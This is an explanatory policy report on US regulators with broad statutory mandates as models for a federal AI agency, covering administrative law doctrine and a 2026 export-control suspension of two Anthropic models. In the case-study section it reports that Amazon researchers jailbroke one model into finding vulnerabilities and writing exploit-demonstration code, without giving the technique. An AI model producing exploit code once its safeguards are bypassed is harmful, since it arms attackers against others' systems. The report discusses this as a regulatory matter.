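# US Regulators with Broad Mandates as Models for a Federal AI Agency

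## What it means for a regulator to act without a new statute

Congress creates federal regulatory agencies by law to oversee an industry or a kind of conduct, such as banking, medicines, aviation, nuclear power, or advertising. It sets the agency's goals and limits in an act and leaves the detail to the agency. The agency then writes rules that bind companies, inspects them, and orders particular companies to stop or change what they are doing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices, has worked under such an act since 1914. People who want a federal regulator for frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable AI models) often cite agencies of this kind, mostly because they can act faster than Congress. New models appear every few months, and an act of Congress can take years.

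Competing plans for such a regulator include the multimember commission proposed in Cass Sunstein's *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026) and the FRONTIER Act, a bill under which the government would license private assessors of AI developers. In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the President may dismiss FTC commissioners at will, which removed most of the legal protection for agency independence.

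### Two meanings of the phrase

"Acting without a new statute" can describe two quite different situations, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

Sometimes a regulator acts without a new statute by making rules for decades under its founding act. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), for example, can change what a listed company must disclose to investors without a new vote in Congress.

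At other times it means that an agency applies old powers to a technology nobody had in mind when Congress granted them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Federal Trade Commission*, the FTC filed a complaint in 2021 against the chip company Nvidia's proposed $40 billion purchase of Arm, which designs processors, and Nvidia abandoned the deal. The ban on mergers that may substantially lessen competition dates from the Clayton Act of 1914, three decades before the first transistor was built.

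Creating a new agency requires an act of Congress. An existing agency can act without one, but only with the powers it already has, over the companies it already covers. Even the FTC's general power to investigate businesses does not extend to banks or common carriers. Under the major questions doctrine, courts may also refuse to let an agency use an old statute to decide a question of great economic or political significance unless Congress clearly authorized it.

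Neither meaning allows an agency to create itself. Congress must give an agency the power to write rules by statute before the agency can write any, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Law Primer* (2014). A President can open an office by executive order, but the order cannot give that office power over private companies unless a law confers it. The Environmental Protection Agency also depended on statutes, even though Congress passed no founding act for it. President Nixon assembled the agency in 1970 through a reorganization plan, using authority Congress had given him, and the powers he moved into it came from existing statutes.

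### From statute to order

National bank regulation is the simplest example of the chain. Congress has authorized the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Treasury bureau that charters and supervises national banks, to set minimum levels of capital and to stop "unsafe or unsound" practices. An agency's **enabling statute** is the act that creates it or gives it powers, and its **mandate** is the wording in that act that sets what the agency must pursue and how far it may go. The OCC's mandate here is very short, and Congress did not include a list of unsafe practices.

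The OCC can use four tools without going back to Congress. It can issue a **rule** requiring every national bank to hold a minimum amount of capital against its loans. It can also publish **guidance**, for instance on how a bank should check the computer models it uses to approve borrowers. Guidance gives the agency's view and does not itself bind anyone, but a bank that ignores it may be questioned during an **examination**. Officials conduct examinations on a regular cycle, reviewing loan files and talking to staff, and do not need to suspect a violation first. If they find many loans that the bank will never collect, and the managers won't deal with the problem, the OCC can issue an **order** requiring that one bank to stop this kind of lending or raise a set amount of capital by a certain date.

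A rule made this way has the force of law. A federal appeals court wrote in 1987 that an agency issuing one "stands in the place of Congress and makes law". The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) quotes the line and gives the usual reasons for allowing agencies to do this. Agencies have technical expertise that Congress lacks, and Congress can still repeal a rule, rewrite the statute or withhold funding. The usual objection is that voters cannot vote out the officials who write the rules, and that those officials may drift from what Congress intended. Congress can guard against drift by writing narrower instructions, but these leave the agency less discretion to respond to things Congress did not foresee, so a drafter has to decide how much drift to risk.

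### How Congress arrived at the model

The pattern began with railroads. After the Civil War, private railroads held local monopolies and gave rebates to large shippers, so farmers with small loads paid more. States tried to regulate the railroads first, without much success. In 1886 the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law on railroad rates, ruling that the power to regulate interstate commerce belonged to Congress. Congress responded the next year with the Interstate Commerce Act, which created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC).

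The National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)* reproduces the statute, which already contained much of what later drafters copied. The ICC had five commissioners with staggered terms, no more than three of them from one party and none with a financial interest in a railroad. The President could remove a commissioner for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", wording that Congress reused for the FTC. The ICC could demand books, contracts and testimony, and could require annual reports from every railroad, detailed enough to show the salaries paid to each class of employee.

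The ICC had little power to act on this information. Congress required charges to be "reasonable and just" but gave the ICC no express power to set them. When the commissioners found a violation, they wrote a report and sent the railroad a notice to stop. If the railroad ignored the notice, they had to petition a federal court, which treated their findings as prima facie evidence that the railroad could try to disprove. The ICC's power to make general rules covered little beyond its own hearings and the railroads' paperwork. It was also not very independent from day to day, because the Secretary of the Interior had to approve its staff's pay and its expenses, and its annual report went to Congress through him.

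The National Archives judges the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 "not very effective" in practice and counts the annual reports it required among the few provisions that worked. In 1897 the Supreme Court confirmed that the act gave the Interstate Commerce Commission no power to set rates, and Congress granted that power only in the Hepburn Act of 1906. The commission, often cited as the origin of the broad-mandate model, had a broad goal and good access to information for nineteen years but needed a new statute before it could act on either.

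In 1914, Congress gave the FTC a looser mandate. It banned "unfair methods of competition" across most of the economy and left five commissioners to decide which methods were unfair. In 1938, Congress also banned "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The FTC (2025) summarizes the legal authority it has under these bans.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order a company to file written reports, even for a study with no enforcement purpose, and it can demand documents and testimony. If it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, it issues a complaint, and the company either settles or contests the charges before an administrative law judge, an agency official who hears cases. Either side can appeal to the commissioners, and a company that loses there can appeal to a federal court of appeals. An order generally becomes binding 60 days after the company receives it,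 but the FTC must still go to court to collect a civil penalty.

An FTC order binds only the company it names. But once the commissioners have decided in a contested case that a practice is unfair or deceptive, and have issued a final order, the FTC can seek penalties from other companies that knew of the decision and continued the practice. It usually proves they knew by showing that it had sent them a copy or synopsis of the decision. If a practice is widespread, the FTC can write a rule instead, though since 1975 Congress has required extra steps for rules of this type, including hearings with some cross-examination. The FTC also relies on guidance. The statute defines "unfair", but the working definition of "deceptive" comes from a policy statement that the FTC wrote itself.

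The FTC's history also shows how loosely people use the phrase "without a new statute". The agency has applied the same few statutory words to radio, television and the internet, but Congress has also kept adding to them. In 1976 it required advance notice of large mergers, in 2003 it required drug companies to file certain agreements, and in 2006 it gave the FTC powers over cross-border fraud. The FTC now works under more than 80 statutes, by the Supreme Court's count. Its broad mandate let it act between new statutes, sometimes for a long time, which is a weaker claim than saying it never needed another one.

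Congress set up many agencies as commissions during the New Deal of the 1930s. The SEC and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) both date from 1934, with mandates built on phrases such as "the public interest". The new agencies had no common procedure, so Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) in 1946 to supply one. The APA applies to both executive and independent agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Brief Overview of Rulemaking and Judicial Review*. Its procedures apply unless an agency's own statute provides different ones.

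Under the APA, an agency usually makes a rule through **notice and comment**. The agency publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and cites its legal authority for the rule. Anyone may comment, typically for at least 30 days. The agency then publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose and its answers to the comments, and normally waits at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. An agency can skip these steps when it issues guidance. It can also skip them for a rule if they would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest", under the **good cause exception**.

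According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Legislative Branch*, an agency that stays within its delegated authority and follows the APA may write and enforce its rules, subject to checks by the courts. A court can strike down a rule if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its statute, violated a constitutional right or skipped a required procedure. It can also order an agency to act after an unreasonable delay, which matters for any bill whose sponsors worry more about a regulator that does nothing than one that does too much.

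### The precedents

An **executive agency** answers directly to the President, who can dismiss its head for any reason. Congress designed **independent agencies** to have more freedom from presidential control, traditionally through a multimember commission and **for-cause removal**, meaning that the President could dismiss a member only for reasons such as neglect of duty.

The label "independent" is imprecise. The Congressional Research Service lists six common signs of independence, including the right to go to court without the Justice Department, but an agency need not have all six. The SEC's statute does not explicitly protect its commissioners from removal, but lower courts have read that protection into it. A statute on government paperwork also contains an official list of "independent regulatory agencies". The version in Justia's *2016 US Code* (2016) still included the ICC, which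 Congress had abolished in 1995. Congress added the OCC to the list in 2010, according to amendment notes reproduced by CustomsMobile, although the OCC is part of the Treasury.

The last column of the table shows each agency's structure as Congress designed it. For most of the independent agencies, the leaders' protection against removal is now doubtful or gone. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) predicts that the June ruling will reach dozens of commissions, with the Federal Reserve as the exception.

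| Agency | Founding | Mandate, in a few words | Main powers | Form as designed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCC (bank regulator) | 1863, National Currency Act | Safety and soundness of national banks | Charters, rules, examination, orders | Executive, inside the Treasury |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 1906, Pure Food and Drug Act | Drugs that are safe and (since 1962) effective; safe food | Approval before sale, factory inspection, rules | Executive |
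| Federal Reserve (bank regulator and central bank) | 1913, Federal Reserve Act | Sound banks, alongside monetary policy | Rules, examination, orders, approval of bank mergers | Independent board |
| FTC | 1914, FTC Act | No unfair competition; no unfair or deceptive practices | Reports, investigations, orders, rules | Independent commission |
| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (bank regulator) | 1933, Banking Act | Protection of depositors | Deposit insurance, examination, orders, winding up failed banks | Independent board |
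| SEC | 1934, Securities Exchange Act | Public interest and protection of investors | Disclosure rules, registration, examination, orders | Independent commission |
| FCC | 1934, Communications Act | "Public interest, convenience, and necessity" | Broadcast and spectrum licenses, rules, fines | Independent commission |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 1958, Federal Aviation Act | Safety of civil aviation | Certification of aircraft, airlines and pilots; rules; inspection; emergency orders | Executive |
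| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | 1974, Energy Reorganization Act | "Adequate protection" of public health and safety | Licenses, rules, inspection, shutdown orders | Independent commission |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | 2010, Dodd-Frank Act | No unfair, deceptive or abusive practices in consumer finance | Rules, examination, orders, penalties | Independent, under a single director |

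People who want AI models checked before release often cite the FAA and the FDA. Presidents have always been able to dismiss the heads of both agencies at will, so neither agency was ever independent in that sense. The FDA began inside the Department of Agriculture and is now part of the Department of Health and Human Services. The FAA was a free-standing agency for nine years before it joined the Department of Transportation in 1967, but during those years it was run by a single administrator whom the President could dismiss at will.

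Both agencies nonetheless hold some of the strongest powers in the table. A company cannot sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, and an airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of airliner until the FAA certifies the design. The NRC has a comparable power over reactors, but Congress made it an independent commission. The drafters of an AI bill can therefore decide how much power the agency should have over companies separately from how independent it should be of the President.

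## Checking what existing law already allows

A new agency is worth creating only if existing law leaves an important gap. Such a gap became harder to show in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used an export statute to make Anthropic, which develops Claude, withdraw its two newest models in one evening.

Five existing powers matter most for frontier developers. The weakest belongs to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models.

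| Power | What the government can compel | From whom | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | A license before controlled technology goes abroad or to a foreign national | Anyone who holds the technology | Use by Americans at home; possibly all online use of a model |
| Defense Production Act | Priority for defense contracts; information about an industry | Companies that matter to national defense | No clear way to keep a product off the market |
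| FTC Act | Reports, documents, testimony; an end to unfair or deceptive practices | Most businesses, except banks and common carriers | No test or approval before release |
| Procurement | Contract terms | Companies that sell to the government | Sales to everyone else |
| CAISI testing | Nothing | Developers that agree to it | The developer's consent |

### Contracts, reports and voluntary tests

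Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the President can make a company fill defense contracts before its other orders and can demand information about what an industry can produce. In October 2023, President Biden used the information power in Executive Order 14110 to make developers of the largest AI models report on their training and safety tests. President Trump rescinded that order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so the reporting requirement ended the day he took office.

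Procurement gives officials leverage over any company that wants government business. In 2026 the government proposed contract terms that would give it free rein over the AI tools it buys, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company objected to military use of its models for fully automated killing and mass domestic surveillance. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the designation "legally dubious". Anthropic challenged it in court and kept releasing models to other customers. Procurement law has no safety goal of its own, so officials can use it to demand more caution or, as in this case, to press for fewer limits on the use of AI.

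The FTC can look further into an AI developer's business by ordering reports, and it could treat a false claim about safety testing as deceptive. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on September 30, 2026, that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the investigation concerned safety and had been under way for weeks. To prove that a practice is unfair, however, the FTC must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. That test suits a chatbot that harms its users better than a model that helps a foreign army. The FTC also cannot require a company to pass a safety test before releasing a model.

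CAISI tests models before release, but only when the developer agrees. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and no statute lets it demand access to a model or block a release. NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI provide access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service points out that the agreements left out some frontier developers and did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Several bills would give CAISI or the Commerce Department compulsory powers.

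### The executive order of June 2

Trump built on this voluntary approach in an order he signed on June 2, 2026. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to design a framework for reviewing models with advanced cyber capabilities. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", with the help of a classified benchmark. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. A draft from May allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order does not mention CAISI, and Commerce has only a consulting role, through NIST's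 director.

The Congressional Research Service lists some obvious weaknesses. A developer can decline to take part, 30 days may be too short to find the risks, and Trump provided no new money.

Section 3 of the order also states that nothing in that section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. Section 5, a routine clause, leaves every agency's legal powers unchanged. It turned out to matter more than the statement in Section 3 because those powers included export control.

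### How Commerce took two models off the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The two share an underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards that block dangerous requests, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

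Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

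At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg saw a copy, and The Straits Times carried its report, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a license to give either of two AI models to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including those in the United States and its own foreign employees. It faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

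Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restriction was necessary, and a Commerce spokesperson declined to comment. Most of what the public learned about the government's reasons came from officials speaking to reporters and from a former official:

- A senior administration official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.
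- David Sacks, who had been the White House's AI czar, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that Anthropic had refused. He described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon", as Rozenshtein reports.
- Officials were also worried that Mythos had gone to partners with close links to China, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

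In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and previously known, and said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It later tested the Amazon finding on other models and reported that all of them, including its own less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But the government had not published its own evidence, so outsiders could not tell whether Commerce had stopped a serious threat or overreacted to a small one.

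Anthropic and Commerce settled the matter through daily talks after the company's technical staff met department officials on June 15. On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that allowed more than 100 American companies and agencies, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5. On June 30, after 18 days of controls, he lifted the license requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

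Anthropic made concessions. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said it blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also stopped more coding requests that were harmless. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work alongside its evaluators, and computing power for its tests. Lutnick wrote in his June 30 letter that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for future models, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. He reserved the right to restore the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to the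 Reuters account in LB.ua's *США скасували обмеження щодо доступу для іноземців до найпотужніших ШІ-моделей компанії Anthropic* (2026).

Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* quotes a public post in which Commerce Secretary Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. No statute directs the Commerce Secretary to approve AI models. Lutnick was describing something very like the mandatory preclearance that Trump had disclaimed four weeks earlier.

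### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations, which Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. BIS can privately notify a single company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a license. The requirement applies immediately, without notice and comment. BIS had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never before to restrict access to an AI model.

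Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions Lutnick cited. One is a regulation on exports for military-intelligence use in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It fits badly because Lutnick restricted foreigners from every country and did not identify a military-intelligence use. The other, a section of the 2018 act, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

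Both provisions apply only if Anthropic was exporting something, which is the most doubtful part of the case. A model consists of its weights, billions of numbers that the developer sets in training. Sending the weights abroad would very likely be an export, and under the "deemed export" rule, showing them to a foreign employee in California would probably count too. But an ordinary user receives only the model's answers over the internet, never the weights. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not the same as releasing it, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

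Commerce has two possible answers. The first is that access may give away some of the technology, because a foreign laboratory can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the replies, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this weak because the deemed-export rule exempts the version of a program that runs on a computer, even though people can reconstruct the source code from it. The second answer is that an individual reply could be controlled technology if it contained information needed for, say, a cyberattack tool. Rozenshtein considers that arguable, but it would support a ban on dangerous replies more easily than a ban on all foreign use. He also notes that in January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

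Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access, sued on June 23; Anthropic did not sue. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion filed, and the deal with Anthropic left the legal question open.

Even if the order was lawful, it may not work as well a second time. It removed the models from the American market only because Anthropic could not tell its users apart by nationality. The company has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect citizenship data, according to HSF Kramer. A developer that can check nationality can obey the same order and keep serving every American user, including any who plan a cyberattack.

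### What the speed cost

*Presidential Regulation* (Meyer and Sitaraman 2025) had already described the wider pattern. Presidents increasingly regulate the domestic economy with powers over foreign affairs, national security and emergencies, and courts defer to them on those subjects far more than to an ordinary agency. The authors consider the result "less transparent, less accountable, and less stable" than legislation or normal administrative law. They blame several causes, including polarization and inaction in Congress. A reviewer for the legal journal Jotwell thinks the decline of Congress is the main one.

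Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) apply this criticism to the events of June 2026 in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, and the facts fit it well. The public saw the wording of the letter only because Bloomberg obtained it. Anthropic had no hearing before the order took effect and no published standard to meet, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. The rules then changed twice in 18 days, and businesses abroad could not know when they would regain a tool they had paid for.

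The administration dealt with OpenAI even more informally. It reportedly asked the company to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model, and on June 26 OpenAI released the model to a short list of partners the government had approved. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the need for testing but objected to "the government picking the customers".

The best defense of all this is speed. Commerce acted three days after Fable 5 came out, whereas notice and comment would normally have taken at least two months, on top of the time to write the rule. If Sacks was right about the jailbreak, attackers could have used the model during that time. Commerce's spokesman, Benno Kass, also cited speed in resolving the matter, saying the department had dealt with its concerns "in just two weeks".

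That is a good argument for letting officials act first in an emergency, but a much weaker one for withholding their reasons afterwards. Congress could write a statute that allows an immediate order and then requires the agency to publish its evidence and hold a prompt hearing. Anthropic itself said, in its statement on the day of the order, that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process. HSF Kramer worries that although the review Trump created is formally voluntary, a developer that stays out risks a sudden export order. Taking part did not protect Anthropic, which had given the government a preview of its model before release.

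### Relying on liability and competition

In September 2026, Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Its measures are mostly voluntary, such as using internal and external auditors to assess safety, but it leaves room for later regulation, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Trump has encouraged "self-policing", and companies can ignore the accord without breaking any law.

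Two of the signatories are prominent opponents of going further. Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Senator Elizabeth Warren counts Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang among the technology leaders who resist meaningful federal regulation of their businesses.

Supporters of relying on existing law argue that people injured by a product can sue its maker, so a developer that expects to pay damages has a reason to be careful. They add that customers can leave a developer whose models are unsafe, and that courts routinely apply old rules on negligence and fraud to new products without anyone having to predict which models will be dangerous. They also warn that a licensing agency might guess wrong, and that large companies could afford its paperwork more easily than smaller rivals.

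The June episode somewhat supports this view. Before any regulator required it, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. A business partner found the flaw, and Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google then began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

The usual reply is that liability compensates victims only after the harm. A hospital could recover its losses from a week without computers, but a lawsuit cannot undo the deaths that week. The damage from a very capable model could also exceed everything its developer owns, and the threat of damages gives the developer no added reason to prevent losses beyond that amount. Victims may struggle to prove which model an attacker used. Competition may also fail to make developers careful, because the people an attack hurts may never have been the developer's customers,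 and a company that delays a release for more testing may lose business to one that doesn't. Ramzanali and Lenhart note that some of the industry's own chief executives now say their race needs guardrails.

So the argument depends largely on the size of the worst plausible accident. Liability and the FTC may well be enough for a chatbot that gives bad tax advice. But if a model can help shut down a power grid, somebody has to check it before the damage occurs, and existing law gives no official the job of regularly inspecting a frontier developer without its consent.

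## Writing the mandate

Anyone drafting a bill to create such an inspector must first decide how much to put in its mandate. For much of the twentieth century, a mandate could be very short. Two of the best-known in American law are only a few words long, and agencies regulated large parts of the economy under them for decades. Judges have since become much less willing to find large powers in short phrases, so a bill that copied the old wording today probably wouldn't give an agency the same powers.

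### Short mandates that lasted

Congress never defined the "public interest, convenience, and necessity" that the FCC must serve when it licenses radio stations. In 1941 the FCC relied on this standard to restrict the national networks, whose contracts tied each local station to one network and gave that network control over much of the station's schedule. The FCC licensed stations, not networks, so it announced that it would refuse a license to any station that signed such a contract.

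NBC sued, arguing that Congress had only wanted the FCC to stop stations from interfering with each other's signals, and that the phrase was unconstitutionally vague if it meant more. In *NBC v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court ruled 5–2 for the FCC. The FCC later relied on the phrase to limit how many stations one company could own and, from 1949 to 1987, to make broadcasters air opposing views on controversial issues.

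Besides the vague standard, Congress had given the FCC express power to make "special regulations" for stations engaged in "chain broadcasting", the term then used for networks, the business in dispute. People who cite the case as proof that two or three words are enough tend to leave out this specific power.

The FTC's ban on "unfair methods of competition" was just as short. In 1934 the Supreme Court let the agency use it to stop a company from selling penny candy in packages that worked as a lottery for children, even though the practice did not violate the antitrust laws. For its first 48 years, the FTC enforced the ban only case by case and did not claim the power to issue general rules under it.

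### An intelligible principle

The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and the **nondelegation doctrine** forbids Congress to give that power away. Since 1928 courts have asked whether Congress supplied an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency.

Congress failed this test in *Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* (1935). The National Industrial Recovery Act let the President approve "codes of fair competition" for entire industries, usually drafted by trade associations, and violating a code was a crime. The government prosecuted the Schechters, who ran a Brooklyn poultry business, under the poultry code. The Supreme Court unanimously threw out the convictions because Congress had not defined fair competition and the codes could cover wages, hours and trade practices in almost any business. The justices contrasted the Act with the FTC's mandate, which had similar wording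 but required the agency to give each accused company a hearing, with review by a court.

The justices have not used this test to invalidate a federal law since *Schechter*, as The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Delays Delegation's Reckoning for Another Day* points out. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), it upheld an instruction to set air quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health" with an adequate margin of safety. Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion read "requisite" to mean sufficient but not more than necessary, and the Court held that this was enough of a limit.

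Scalia added that Congress must give more guidance when it delegates more power, and substantial guidance for standards that affect the whole economy. He also held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not consider costs when setting these standards, because Congress had not clearly told it to. Sunstein would avoid that problem by adding a sentence or two generally requiring his AI commission to weigh costs and benefits when it makes rules.

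The most recent test came in June 2025. Section 254 of the Communications Act makes telecommunications companies pay into a fund that subsidizes service for rural areas, poorer households, schools and libraries, and the FCC decides how much to collect. The group Consumers' Research argued that these payments were taxes and that Congress had to limit them more strictly. The FCC answered that Congress had listed six principles for the program, named who must pay and identified what the money was for, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers' Research*.

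The justices upheld the fund by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan found "determinate standards" in Section 254, according to the law firm HWG (2025). The ruling depended heavily on the word "sufficient", which restricts the FCC to collecting only enough to support the program. Another law firm, Weil (2025), describes this as a limit on the agency. Kagan did not require Congress to set a maximum figure.

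After *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, a statute has to set out a policy for the agency to follow and place boundaries on its power. Drafters usually remember the policy, since it is the reason for the bill, but are more likely to forget the boundaries.

### Clear authority for major questions

The nondelegation doctrine concerns what Congress may give away. The major questions doctrine concerns whether Congress gave it away clearly enough.

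*West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) concerned the EPA's duty to choose the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants. The agency had set limits so strict that utilities would have had to replace much of their coal power with gas, wind and solar. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that this shift could fit the dictionary definition of a "system", but he ruled against the agency because he doubted that Congress would have used such a vague phrase to give it such a large decision.

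The justices have applied the same reasoning elsewhere. They rejected arguments that a power to "waive or modify" student loan rules let the government cancel $430 billion of debt, and that a duty to ensure "safe and healthful working conditions" supported a vaccine mandate for 84 million people. They asked whether the agency had ever used the power before, how much money was at stake, and whether Congress would normally make such a decision itself.

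The doctrine came up again in the Supreme Court's tariff case, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). President Trump had imposed tariffs on nearly all imports under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a President "regulate" importation during a declared emergency. He claimed the power to tax any product from any country, at any rate, for as long as he chose. Six justices ruled against him on February 20, 2026.

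Only three of the six (Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett) relied on the major questions doctrine, so that part of the opinion lacks a majority. Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. None of the nine verbs Congress had listed in the provision meant "tax". The split offers drafters little reassurance, since an agency that has stretched its statute can lose under either approach.

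Under the part of the opinion that all six joined, a power to "regulate" does not include a power to tax. The government conceded that the SEC cannot tax securities trading, even though Congress told it to regulate that trading. Sunstein suggests that the law might require AI companies to fund his commission. An AI bill would need a separate clause for such a levy, preferably with a limit like "sufficient".

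Roberts, writing for three justices, also refused to make an exception for emergency statutes, and he rejected one for foreign affairs, at least where tariffs are concerned. His reasoning suggests another weakness in the export order against Anthropic, the first of its kind. But he left open whether an exception applies to other foreign affairs powers, and the three dissenters would read such powers broadly, so it is hard to predict how the Court would rule on a case like Anthropic's.

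His opinion also notes that when Congress has delegated tariff powers, it has used words like "duty" and set strict limits. One provision allows a surcharge of up to 15% for 150 days. Others cap the rate at 50% or require an investigation and public hearings first. These provisions are a useful model for a mandate because they show that Congress can give a President or an agency a drastic power, provided it names the power and sets its limits.

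### The judges' own reading

Under the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, a judge who found a statute ambiguous had to accept the agency's interpretation if it was reasonable, even if the judge would have read the statute differently. The Court overruled *Chevron* on June 28, 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now find the best reading of a statute themselves. They can still consider the agency's view, particularly if the agency adopted it soon after the law passed and has kept to it since.

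But sometimes the best reading is that Congress left the choice to the agency. The Regulatory Review's *The End of the Chevron Era* (2024) quotes the passage drafters should know on how statutes do this. Some "expressly delegate" the authority to give meaning to a particular term. Others tell an agency to "fill up the details" of a scheme, or use a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". In those cases judges respect the delegation, but they decide how far it extends and check that the agency stayed within it and reasoned properly.

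Under *Chevron*, a drafter could leave a term undefined and expect the agency to define it. Now a judge may decide what an undefined term means, so a drafter who wants the agency to decide has to say so in the statute.

### Net neutrality and two definitions

The FCC's net neutrality rules stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful websites. The agency's authority to make them depended on two definitions in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. A "telecommunications service" transmits information of the user's choosing without changing it. An "information service" offers a "capability" for acquiring, storing, retrieving or otherwise handling information. Congress put providers of telecommunications services under strict "common carrier" duties, originally written for businesses like railroads and telephone companies, and left information services almost unregulated.

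At first the FCC treated internet access as an information service, and in 2005 the Supreme Court, applying *Chevron*, upheld that view for cable companies. The FCC adopted net neutrality rules in 2010 without changing the label. A federal appeals court rejected the main ones in 2014, holding that the agency could impose duties of this kind only on common carriers. The FCC then had to change the label to get the rules it wanted:

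| Year | President | FCC's label for internet access | Net neutrality rules | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Obama | Telecommunications service | Adopted | Upheld under *Chevron* |
| 2017 | Trump | Information service | Removed | Upheld in the main under *Chevron* |
| 2024 | Biden | Telecommunications service | Restored | Set aside in January 2025 |

The statute's wording did not change during those nine years. The same appeals court accepted the first two orders, although they contradicted each other, because it found each order's reading of the statute permissible.

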